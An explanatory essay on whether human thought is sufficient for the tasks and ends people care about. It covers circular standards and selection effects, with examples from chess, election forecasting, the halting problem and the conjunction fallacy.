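# Is human thought sufficient for what humans care about? The claim, and the circularity of judging intelligence by human standards

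## What the claim says and the ways it can be read

The sufficiency claim is that human thought is adequate for the tasks humans care about. People seldom state it explicitly, but it is a premise in disputes about the limits of knowledge and, more recently, about how far machines could surpass people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, hold a strong form of it. They think there are few real-world mental tasks on which human limits are severe enough for machines to far surpass people, as they did in chess. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine ability, has conjectured that intelligence has an upper bound, that smart people fall only somewhat short of it, and that external tools can supply most of what they lack.

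In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) take a position that supports the claim on one reading and contradicts it on another. They argue that people are good at a narrow range of tasks that mattered to their survival, and feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. They accept that people do well at what human existence required, but add that many tasks beyond human ability are also useful and important. The terms of the question therefore need to be defined before it can be answered.

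The answer affects how people judge machines, because many of the standards they use are based on human abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers track progress towards it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that these problems are often a sample of the real-world problems that scientists want to solve. If human thought is sufficient for everything people care about, matching it is a natural end point for machines. If it is not, there is more progress to make after machines match people, and a benchmark made of familiar problems may leave out much of what people would want from a machine.

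Some readings of the sufficiency claim are true but uninformative. The claim becomes a tautology, a statement that holds whatever the facts are, if "tasks humans care about" comes to mean "tasks humans can do". A circular standard is one drawn from the thing it is used to judge, so that the thing cannot fail it. A grocer who checks his scales with a weight he cut to size on those same scales will always find them accurate. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when something related to the result filters the cases before anyone looks at them. For example, a survey of only a running club's members would make the whole town seem fit. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, finds this distortion in the study of intelligence itself, because researchers look for intelligence in domains that people easily understand.

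### Whose thought

"Human thought" can mean what one person can think without any tools, which is limited. Yampolskiy imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI which cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The company defends its product by saying that most people cannot do these things either. Many of the same people could do the multiplication in a minute or two with pencil and paper.

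Larger tools extend human abilities further. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that a peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale descends for miles, and that people have gone faster and deeper in metal shells they designed. But a defender of the sufficiency claim has to say which tools count. If any software counts, every success of a machine is also a success of "a person with tools", and the two can't be compared. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by referring to people with "simple automated tools".

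The phrase can also mean an organisation, or a whole civilisation working over centuries. Noahpinion gives the example of Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. No single employee knows how to make them, because the knowledge consists of many small tricks spread among many people.

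The verdict on machines can depend on whether they are compared with one person or with all of humanity. Yampolskiy suggested in 2021 that an AI system combining all the abilities machines then had would on average outperform any one person across all possible problem domains, but perhaps not humanity considered as a single agent. People cannot easily transfer their skills to one another, so no individual has them all.

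### How good is sufficient

On the weakest reading, thought is sufficient if it could do the task in principle. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk hold that the brain is general in this sense, like a Turing machine, an abstract computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that this is obvious, and reply that even if it were true, real people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

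Chess illustrates the difference between being able to do something in principle and being able to do it in practice. With unlimited paper and patience, a person could work through a chess program's instructions by hand and play the program's moves. But if the program examines a million positions a second and the person manages one a minute, one second of the program's work would take the person almost two years without sleep, which is too long for any game with a clock.

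Judging ability in practice requires a standard, and someone has to choose it. Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history, is actually good at chess. He is good compared with other people, but not compared with the best chess programs. His thought is more than sufficient for winning tournaments against people, but often insufficient for finding the best move.

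In its most demanding sense, "sufficient" means that people come close to the best possible performance, leaving little headroom above them. Headroom can be small because of irreducible error, which no reasoner can remove with the information available. Being close to the best possible differs from being good enough. A forecast can be as good as any forecast could be and still be too vague to act on, and two friends can enjoy a game of chess full of blunders.

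### Tasks and ends

An end is a state of affairs that someone wants. A task is a specified piece of work meant to bring it about. Freedom from toothache is an end, and filling a tooth is a task. Several tasks may serve the same end, or there may be none that anybody knows of. For example, people wanted to be rid of smallpox for centuries before there was a vaccine.

"Tasks humans care about" can mean the tasks people now take up or the ends they want to achieve. The first reading has a selection effect, since people mostly take up tasks they have some idea how to do. Ends are not selected this way, because people can want things they have no idea how to get. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI partly by the scope of the tasks they cover: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything humans can do that is important. Narrowing "anything important" to "anything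 humans can do that is important" excludes the cases in which people want something and cannot get it, which are the cases that could refute the sufficiency claim.

The list of tasks also changes as machines take some of them over. José Hernández-Orallo, writing for the OECD, notes that automation tends to leave people with new subsidiary work, such as when restaurant customers type their own orders into a phone. The customers still want dinner, but their task has changed. A claim about the tasks people take up may therefore cover a different list in 2026 than it did in 1950.

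### The readings side by side

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) examines a related idea, a machine that can solve any problem, and finds it either impossible or empty. Some problems are provably beyond every algorithm, so no machine could qualify unless the problems are restricted. If someone restricts them until a machine can solve them all, the restriction is the entire content of the definition. The sufficiency claim depends on its restrictions in the same way. Its ambiguities combine to give eighteen possible readings before anyone sets a pass mark, and these seven cover most of what people mean.

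| Whose thought | Sense of "sufficient" | For what | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | Able in practice | Every task people take up | Plainly false | Most people cannot multiply 317 by 913 in their heads |
| People with tools | Able in practice, with the pass mark at what skilled people achieve | Tasks people take up | Trivially true | The standard is circular |
| Anyone with unlimited time, memory and data | Able in principle | Any task a computer could do | Trivially true, if a brain can follow any program | The idealisation removes the limits that people actually have |
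| People with simple tools | Close to the best possible | Every task people take up | Plainly false | Chess programs play far better than any person |
| Teams with simple tools | Close to the best possible | Most tasks, or a named one such as forecasting | Open to evidence | Headroom may differ from task to task |
| Civilisation today | Able in practice | Every end people have | Plainly false | Some cancers have no cure |
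| Civilisation over centuries | Able in practice | The ends people have | Open to evidence | People have reached some old ends and not others |

It matters whether the claim is about every task or most tasks. Chess refutes the first version but barely weakens the second. Narayanan and Kapoor make the second kind of claim, and they name chess as an exception.

### Lunch, an election and a cancer

Choosing where to eat seems to be the safest case for the claim that human thought is sufficient. Noahpinion remarks that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but only like a fairly smart ordinary person on the subject of lunch, and suggests that no machine may ever be much better at choosing lunch than the most thoughtful people. The case is safe partly because the diner both makes the choice and grades it. If the standard is contentment, a contented diner cannot have failed.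 But if the goal is the meal the diner would have enjoyed most within walking distance, a contented diner can have chosen wrongly, and would struggle to notice after eating only one of the possible lunches. If the goal is a healthy old age, contentment is even weaker evidence of a good choice, because the diner can't taste how lunch affects long-term health.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They have defined all the ambiguous terms, so the prediction can be tested against evidence such as vote counts. Morris (2026) reports in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* that, before the American midterms of November 2026, eight forecasters and betting markets put the Democrats' chance of winning the House of Representatives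 at between 84 and 98 per cent. The Democrats won it easily. The Senate forecasts varied much more, from even odds to 82 per cent.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasters with a betting market on 16 of those races. It uses the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The forecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101, assuming the Democrat wins the one undecided race. Morris and Good Judgment were both grading their own side's forecasts, and 16 races from one election is a small sample.

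Contests between people and machines are closer to what the prediction is about. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been about 20 points. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that two AI models took the top places in another Metaculus competition in early September 2026. One would expect a near-tie between people and machines if both had run into irreducible error, but also if the machines were passing human level and still improving.

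Even a forecast that nobody could improve can be of little use to the person who asked for it. The day before the vote, Good Judgment's forecasters gave the Democrat in the Kansas Senate race a 55 per cent chance, and he won. Perhaps nobody could have done better with the information available, but an official who had to prepare for one senator or the other still learned very little. The forecasters' thinking was sufficient for the forecasting task but not for the official's purpose.

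The gap between task and goal is widest with cancer. Skilled medical teams perform definite tasks, such as reading a scan or choosing among approved drugs, to a standard their profession accepts. The goal is for the patient to survive free of the disease, and many patients don't, so the claim that human thought is sufficient for that goal today is plainly false.

It is still an open question whether thought is what is in short supply. On a podcast from the digital-rights group EFF, Narayanan says that doctors are limited by how much medical research has learned about the body and drugs, and that faster computing would not help. A defender of the sufficiency claim can therefore argue that human thought is adequate and the facts are missing. But choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results also take thought, and a better thinker might need fewer experiments. A new cure would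 count against the claim if someone could have found it in existing data, but not if finding it required a new instrument.

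## Why the claim looks true by definition

The sufficiency claim can seem too obvious to need evidence, because a short argument appears to prove it:

1. People care only about tasks they can conceive.
2. Given time, people can do any task they can conceive.
3. So human thought is sufficient for the tasks people care about.

Karl Marx made much the same claim in *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859): "mankind always sets itself only such tasks as it can solve". He was writing about how one economic order replaces another, and he argued that a task arises only when the material conditions for its solution already exist or are forming. His version is therefore a claim about history, which facts can contradict. If it covers tasks of every kind, it is false, because alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold with furnaces and acids, which no amount of skill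 could have achieved. Both premises of the three-step argument also fail on closer examination, though the argument looks safer than Marx's because it seems to depend only on what its words mean.

### Wanting something without knowing how to get it

People care only about tasks they can conceive, because nobody can want work done without some idea of what the work is. But they can care about an end without being able to conceive the tasks that would achieve it. A farmer with an infected wound in 1500 wanted to live, and an antibiotic might have saved him. He could not have wanted anyone to develop one, because nobody yet knew that bacteria existed.

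In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished wishing for an end from choosing the means to it. People wish to be healthy, for example, and choose the acts that will make them healthy. They can wish for impossible things, such as immortality, but anyone who claimed to choose immortality would sound silly. They can also wish for things they could never bring about themselves, such as victory for a particular athlete. If "what people care about" includes what they wish for, it extends well beyond the tasks they can conceive.

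### Problems that people can state but not solve

The other premise is that people can do whatever they can conceive, given time. Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly wrote in his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* that if people can frame a question at all, it is also possible to answer it. *Marx's Errors* (2022), a blog post, compares this remark with Marx's sentence and rejects both, calling Marx's claim closer to a religious belief than to a scientific observation.

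Mathematics has many problems that are easy to state and very hard to solve. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in effect, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two prime numbers, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. A child can understand the conjecture and check it for small numbers. Over the next 250 years, mathematicians neither proved it nor found an exception.

A defender of the premise can answer that 250 years was not enough. The words "given time" allow this answer to every failure, however long it lasts, so no failure could count against the premise. Adding a deadline makes the premise testable, but it is then often false, as in the case of the farmer, who had perhaps a week.

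Some problems could not be solved even with unlimited time. The halting problem is to find a single method that always correctly determines whether any given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Plus Magazine explains that Alan Turing's 1937 paper on his abstract machines led to a proof that no such method exists.

The proof starts by supposing that somebody has written the method as a program, the checker. A programmer then uses the checker to write a second program, the spoiler, which takes the text of any program as its input. The spoiler runs the checker to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. If the checker's answer is "stops", the spoiler goes into an endless loop, and if the answer is "runs for ever", the spoiler stops. When the programmer gives the spoiler its own text, the spoiler therefore does the opposite of what the checker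 answers. The checker is wrong about the spoiler, so no checker can be right about every program.

Running a program and watching it doesn't solve the problem. If the program stops, the observer has an answer, but a program that is still running after a year may stop tomorrow or never. A working checker would settle Goldbach's conjecture without any further mathematics. A programmer could write a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upward and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. The program would stop if and only if the conjecture is false.

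### Limits on people and limits on every reasoner

The proof is about machines, but it also covers people who follow rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains that logicians call a method "effective" if it has a finite number of exact instructions, gives the result in a finite number of steps, and could be carried out by an unaided person, at least in principle. The thesis, named after Turing and Alonzo Church, is that Turing's machines can carry out every such method. If the thesis is right, no set of instructions would let a person solve the general halting problem either.

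Some people think that human insight goes beyond following instructions. According to *What are the limits (if any) of computers?*, a set of lecture notes from Sarah Lawrence College, the mind must be equivalent in power to a Turing machine if it is a kind of computer. Someone who denies that the mind is a computer can hope that people escape the proof that no single method judges every program correctly, but nobody has found a person who can do this. The proof still leaves plenty for people and machines to do, because it doesn't rule out judging any particular program correctly.

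Failing at the general halting problem is therefore poor evidence that human thought is inferior, because a cleverer reasoner that also worked by following a program would fail too. Irreducible error in forecasting is similar in this respect.

Goldbach's conjecture is harder to classify. A better mathematician might prove it easily, or it might have no proof that any reasoner could find. People can seldom tell which kind of limit they have reached while a problem is unsolved. Mathematicians tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years, and they couldn't be certain that people were able to prove it until Andrew Wiles did so in the 1990s.

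How much the difference matters depends on what "sufficient" means. If it means close to the best possible, only failures that a better reasoner could have avoided count against human thought, but if it means good enough to achieve the goal, every failure counts. For example, an engineer may want a tool that can check any program for endless loops, which nobody could build. Her failure to get one counts against human thought only in the second sense.

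### Two meanings of "conceive"

The argument still sounds convincing after these counterexamples, mostly because "conceive" can mean two things. In a thin sense, the farmer could conceive of a cure, since he could think of "whatever would heal this wound". In a thick sense, conceiving of a task means understanding it well enough to start work. For an antibiotic, that would include knowing that microbes cause infections and that some substances kill them without killing the patient.

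In the thin sense of "conceive", people probably do care only about things they can conceive, including their goals. But the premise that people can do what they conceive is false in this sense, because thinking of "whatever would heal this wound" doesn't enable anyone to heal it. That premise is more plausible in the thick sense, though Goldbach's conjecture still counts against it, because a mathematician may understand exactly what a proof would have to establish and still not find one. But in the thick sense it's false that people care only about what they can conceive, because the farmer cared about surviving and had no workable idea of how to do it. The argument needs both premises to be true in the same sense of "conceive", and in each sense at least one of them is false.

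### How the tasks come to fit the people

Experience also seems to confirm the sufficiency claim, since people succeed at most of what they attempt. Several filters help produce this record by removing tasks that people would fail at, so those failures are never counted.

One of them is conceivability. The physicist Arthur Eddington illustrated it with a story, reproduced in MacTutor, an archive on the history of mathematics. A scientist studying sea life examines his catch and concludes that all sea creatures are at least two inches long and have gills. An onlooker objects that the net cannot catch smaller creatures. The scientist replies that anything his net can't catch is outside the scope of his science. The net stands for the senses and intellect that people use to gain knowledge. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has similarly said that people's intelligence seems general to them because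 they see only the problems they can think of.

The scientist's conclusion about length is weaker than the one about gills. Anyone could have predicted the minimum length by measuring the holes in the net, without catching a fish, so that finding is worthless as evidence about the sea. Measuring the holes would not have predicted gills. We can check a record of human success in the same way, by asking how much of it the filters would have produced regardless of people's abilities.

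Scientists also filter their problems on purpose. The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble". *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (Taylor, 1991) quotes him as writing that "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve." Medawar thought that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his competence, and that this was why some of the most important problems in biology were not yet on the agenda of practical research. He was replying to the writer Arthur Koestler, who, according to a reader's review on LibraryThing, had complained that scientists avoid the big, hard questions.

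Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) explains how a whole field can apply this filter without any individual deciding to. Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, compared ordinary research to solving puzzles, which must have solutions. Pieces mixed from two jigsaw boxes, for example, would not make a puzzle. Scientists who share a paradigm, meaning a set of model achievements and assumptions, also share a way of picking problems that they can assume to be soluble. They tend to dismiss other problems as metaphysics or as the concern of another discipline. Kuhn remarked that problems such as curing cancer or securing a lasting peace are often not puzzles, largely because they may have no solution. He thought science seems to advance so quickly partly because scientists concentrate on problems that only their own lack of ingenuity should stop them from solving.

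This is a sensible way to work, and it can still serve people's goals. Visionlearning's *Ideas in Science* notes that problems such as curing cancer are usually too difficult to solve directly, and the University of Bristol's *how to find a problem* advises researchers to break questions such as how to prevent childhood leukaemia into smaller ones. Chemistry World's *Why working on something that's just 'interesting' is not enough* recalls that Medawar himself insisted that scientists who want to make important discoveries must study important problems. But a laboratory can solve every small problem it chose and still be far from preventing leukaemia, because its success rate measures only how well it does on the small problems.

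The filter becomes a circular standard if "important" partly means soluble. The biologist George C. Williams came close to this definition in Edge's *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?* (1998). He suspected that Medawar's phrase was formally correct but no help to anyone trying to find out what science is, and added that a problem has to be soluble to be scientifically important. If that is part of the definition, no scientifically important problem can be insoluble, however badly people want the answer.

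### Wants that shrink to fit

What people can conceive of and which problems they choose both filter the tasks they take up. Another filter affects their goals, which makes it a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to defend the sufficiency claim by restating it in terms of goals.

In the fable of the fox and the grapes, the fox can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster calls a want that has changed in this way an adaptive preference. He was criticizing utilitarianism, the theory that the right policy is the one that best satisfies what people want. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox away from the grapes, since he no longer wants them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his lack of interest is a poor justification for keeping them from him. If preferences could adapt without limit, any policy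 would satisfy them.

The same reasoning applies to the sufficiency claim. If people stopped wanting whatever they could not get, human thought would be sufficient for all their ends, and this would still be true if they were half as clever. People who stop wanting something may also stop looking for a way to get it. *Overly convenient clusters*, an essay on this kind of rationalisation, points out that the fox might have reached the grapes with a ladder or a hook.

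LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes Elster's view that adaptation happens unconsciously and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A survey that asked people what they wanted would therefore miss the wants they had already lost. But adaptation is clearly incomplete. Many people still wish for immortality, which was Aristotle's example of a wish for the impossible, and patients with incurable diseases usually still want a cure. Enough of these wants remain to test the claim, although the test will be too easy if it leaves out everything people have given up on.

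### Who decides what counts as success

The people who do a task often decide what counts as doing it well. A council might choose a standard it can meet, such as repairing every reported pothole within 30 days, although drivers want smooth roads. If drivers have given up reporting potholes, the council can meet its target while the roads are full of them.

Kuhn noticed that scientists' standards also affect who gets the blame when research fails. If an ordinary project doesn't produce a result in the expected range, colleagues usually see this as the scientist's failure, so it counts against that person's skill rather than against human ability in general.

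But the standards people set for themselves can be hard to meet. Throughout the first half of the eighteenth century, scientists tried and failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some proposed changing the law of gravitation at small distances, which would have removed the discrepancy. According to Kuhn, scientists kept the law anyway, and in 1750 one of them found out how to apply it successfully. They had an independent check, because the moon's position in the sky did not depend on what they thought of their theory. They failed by their own standard for decades, so their eventual success is evidence of ability.

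### A thousand possible tasks

An invented example shows how much these filters can change the numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 possible tasks. People can conceive of 200 and do 150. They also take up 150, but they can do only 140 of those because they misjudge their abilities.

| | Can do | Cannot do | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take up | 140 | 10 | 150 |
| Conceive but leave alone | 10 | 40 | 50 |
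| Cannot conceive | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| All possible tasks | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The same people, with the same abilities, succeed at 93 per cent of the tasks they take up (140 of 150), can do 75 per cent of the tasks they can conceive (150 of 200), and can do 15 per cent of all possible tasks (150 of 1,000).

People see the 93 per cent figure in everyday life, because it is based on tasks they have tried. It is also the easiest figure to change without any change in ability. If people dropped the ten tasks they keep failing at, their success rate would rise to 100 per cent. The rate could also fall while their ability improved. Suppose new instruments let people conceive of 400 tasks, of which they are able to do 250, and they try 300 and succeed at 240. They would succeed at 100 more tasks than before, but their success rate would drop to 80 per cent.

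The 75 per cent is more informative because it includes the 40 problems that people have thought of and left alone. Measuring it would mean asking people to attempt tasks they normally avoid. The 15 per cent describes how general human ability is, and nobody could measure it directly, because that would require a list of tasks that nobody can conceive of. It also includes tasks such as memorising a trillion random digits, where a low score would not matter to anyone.

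None of these percentages reflects how much each task matters. The 140 successes might be mostly sorting post and mending fences, and one of the 40 problems left alone might be finding a cure for a common cancer. The sufficiency claim is about what people care about, so testing it means counting people's goals rather than tasks.

Suppose the same people have 20 ends. They can reach 12 of these through tasks they can do. Another five would need tasks that people cannot do but a better reasoner could, including some that nobody has conceived. No reasoner could reach the last three. People then reach 60 per cent of their ends (12 of 20), and 71 per cent of the ends that anyone could reach (12 of 17). The first figure measures whether human thought is good enough to get people what they want, and the second measures how close it comes to the best possible.

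### The claim that is left

Without the tautology, the sufficiency claim is that human thought, with specified tools and time, is enough to reach people's goals. This could be false. To test it, someone has to list those goals, including the ones people have given up as hopeless, before checking which ones people have reached. The test also needs a measure of success that the people being judged don't control. Deaths from a disease are a good measure because a doctor's opinion of her own work doesn't change them.

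Smallpox is evidence in favour of the claim. People wanted to be rid of it long before they knew how, so they can't have chosen this goal because it was easy. Vaccination eventually worked, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

Scurvy, which killed huge numbers of sailors on long voyages, is a less flattering example. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six treatments on twelve sick sailors, two to each treatment, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Lind did not firmly conclude that citrus fruit cures scurvy, and he later recommended a juice concentrated by heating, which destroys much of the vitamin C. The Royal Navy did not begin issuing lemon juice generally until 1795. A better reasoner could have settled the question sooner, without knowing what a vitamin was, by repeating Lind's trial with more sailors and comparing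 the heated juice with fresh fruit. The navy already had the ships, lemons and patients this required. Human thought was sufficient to protect the navy's sailors from scurvy within about half a century, but it was not sufficient for the sailors who wanted to live and died in the meantime.

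## Judging human reasoning by standards that people made

Human reasoning is harder to check than a doctor's success against a disease, because the rules for judging it, including those of logic and probability, also come from human reasoning. Psychologists have tested people against these rules since the 1960s and found that many break them. Some philosophers replied that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational, because the rules get their authority from ordinary people's judgements. If these philosophers are right, part of the claim that human thought is sufficient is true whatever the experiments find.

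### Linda and the four cards

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described an imaginary woman called Linda to groups of students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The psychologists asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second answer.

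That answer must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The probability that two things are both true cannot exceed the probability that one of them is true, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Breaking this rule is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group and report this as a probability. When one group of students ranked statements about Linda by resemblance and another ranked them by probability, the two orders were almost identical.

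The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked another group to rate the probability of each statement separately, which gave them no reason to infer a contrast, and 82 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. The error was less common when the first option was "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" (57 per cent) and when students bet on one of the statements (56 per cent). Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the error on the rating version.

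A game with a die avoids most questions about wording. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and players would win $25 if the sequence they picked turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. Any series of rolls that contains the longer sequence also contains the shorter one, so the shorter one is the better bet. But the extra green makes the longer sequence look more typical of a mostly green die, and 65 per cent of the students who played for real money chose it.

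Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, replicated a later version of the experiment with 1,032 people and a plan registered in advance. Each person estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit one description. The average was 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists", and 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists". The third wording addresses an objection from some critics, who think that "and" can mean adding two groups together, as in "invite friends and colleagues", which would make the larger number reasonable. "And are" is harder to read that way, so the fallacy is real. It does depend on the story, because a second profile, of a rebellious artists' son called James, produced no conjunction effect.

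The error rate also depends on whether people think alone. Charness, Karni and Levin, in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, found that small payments reduced it. Letting people consult each other reduced it much further, especially in groups of three rather than two. The Linda problem is therefore better evidence against the reasoning of one person answering quickly than against the reasoning of a team.

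Peter Wason's selection task tests logical reasoning. Stich's *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) describes a version with four cards, each half covered. Participants have to name the cards they must uncover to find out whether this rule is true of all four: if there is a circle on the left, there is a circle on the right.

| Card | What the participant can see | Uncover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
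| A | A circle on the left | Yes | The rule is false if the right half has no circle |
| B | No circle on the left | No | The rule is only about cards with a circle on the left |
| C | A circle on the right | No | The card fits the rule whatever is on the left |
| D | No circle on the right | Yes | The rule is false if the left half has a circle |

Only five of 128 students got the right answer. The most common wrong answers were A and C together, and A alone. Some students who had chosen only A then uncovered both A and D and found a circle under each cover. Many of them agreed that card D made the rule false, but still insisted that they had only needed to see card A.

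People did far better when the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp, although the logic was the same. In one experiment, 22 out of 24 got it right.

### Cohen's defence of ordinary reasoning

*Rethinking Rationality*, a survey of the dispute, describes a pessimistic interpretation of such results, whose supporters think that ordinary people lack the underlying competence for many reasoning tasks and rely on simple rules of thumb that often mislead them. Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who says "the keys to the shed is missing" has made an error of performance, because she knows the grammar and would correct herself if she noticed.

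The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought that errors of reasoning were all of this kind. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, which first appeared in 1981, he pointed out that the students who do badly in these experiments come from the same population that runs the institutions of modern civilisation. His main argument, as Stich reconstructs it, does not depend on how well those institutions work:

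1. The correct rules of reasoning are the simplest set that fits most of ordinary people's intuitions about which particular inferences are good.
2. A theory of people's competence at reasoning is also the simplest set of rules that fits most of those intuitions.
3. So the theory of competence and the correct rules are always the same.
4. So any mistake that an experiment finds is a slip of performance, and never a sign of faulty competence.

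Cohen modelled the second premise on linguistics. Linguists infer a speaker's grammar from the speaker's judgements about which sentences sound right, and they set aside slips of the tongue. Cohen accepted that people make many errors of reasoning, for example through inattention or poor memory. He denied only that the underlying rules they reason by could be bad.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's work on induction, which is reasoning from what people have observed to what they have not. Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, explain how Goodman tried to answer David Hume's eighteenth-century question of what justifies the belief that bread will nourish people tomorrow because it has in the past. Goodman thought it was a mistake to want a guarantee, because good inductive arguments sometimes have false conclusions.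 He proposed that people justify rules and inferences by bringing them into agreement with each other. They change a rule if it leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change.

Someone might start with the rule that whatever has always happened will keep happening. The rule implies that a man who has woken up every morning of his life will never die. Nobody accepts this, so the rule needs narrowing. Goodman admitted that justifying rules and inferences by their agreement with each other looked circular, but he called the circle "virtuous" because he thought they needed no other justification. The philosopher John Rawls later named the final state of agreement reflective equilibrium.

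In Cohen's version, human competence in reasoning cannot be faulty. He wrote that a different competence, if one existed, "would just generate evidence that called for a revision of the corresponding normative theory". Suppose that everyone, after careful thought, still found Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. By Cohen's reasoning, the theory of probability would then need changing, and everyone would be right. This standard is circular, and it protects people from being found wrong more completely than the habit of taking up only soluble problems does, because people who choose their problems carefully can still fail at some of them.

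Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, argued for a similar conclusion from the nature of belief. He thought that to explain someone's actions by her beliefs and desires, we have to assume that she is rational. If she seems to believe a contradiction, we can no longer describe her in terms of beliefs, so nobody can coherently describe a person who has beliefs but reasons badly. Stich replied that people routinely describe each other's muddles without difficulty. The students who insisted on cards A and C understood the instructions and plainly had a false belief about which cards they needed. In Stich's view, an interpreter has to assume only that other people are similar to her, which allows for any mistake she can imagine making herself.

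### Bad rules in reflective equilibrium

Stich and Nisbett attacked the idea that agreement between rules and inferences is enough to justify either. Their first example is the gambler's fallacy. A roulette player who has lost all evening on the number 17 may think 17 is now more likely to come up, although its chance on a fair wheel never changes. Many players bet this way, and would probably approve of the rule behind their bets if someone stated it to them. Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy, taught in his *Elements of Logic* that when one face of a die has failed to appear in very many throws, it becomes almost certain to appear, and by Goodman's standard he was justified in holding this rule.

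Their second example is about judging medical treatments. Other psychologists had shown people figures like these, but without the cure rates in the last column.

| | Cured | Not cured | Cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 | 87.5 per cent |
| Not treated | 287 | 41 | 87.5 per cent |

The treatment made no difference, since patients recovered equally often without it. But many people concluded that it worked, and gave as their reason that most treated patients had recovered. They were following a rule that they were willing to defend and that would lead them to pay for useless medicine. Stich and Nisbett concede that the evidence that people follow such rules is stronger than the evidence that they would endorse them on reflection.

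A defender of Goodman can answer that these rules are not in a stable equilibrium. A patient teacher could show the gambler that his rule conflicts with his other beliefs, such as that earlier spins of a roulette wheel don't affect later ones. This improves the account of justification but does little to help Cohen. If the correct rules are the ones people would accept after lessons, then people who haven't had the lessons may lack the competence, and an experiment could show that they lack it.

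Stich had another objection to Cohen. French and English speakers have different grammars, and neither grammar is wrong. Competence at reasoning may also vary between people, but two people with conflicting rules for predicting the same die can't both be right. If each person's competence set the standard for that person, any inference, however bad, would be correct for anyone who found it natural. If the majority's competence set the standard, some common errors would become correct. For example, most people expect the children of very tall parents to be just as tall on average, but their heights are on average closer to the population average. Stich later argued in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* that reflective equilibrium can't settle which of several ways of thinking is best.

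He suggested in 1985 that we judge reasoning by the rules that experts accept after reflection. This fits how people behave, since many distrust their intuitions once they learn that statisticians disagree. But Coppée was a kind of expert, and he was wrong about dice. Expert agreement is good evidence when the experts' views have been tested against something besides each other's opinions, as statisticians' views are when they make predictions that can fail.

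More simply, Cohen's argument can't rescue the sufficiency claim because people achieve their ends through performance. If a doctor misjudges a test result because she is distracted, her patient is no better off even if her underlying competence is faultless.

### Who gives the standard answers

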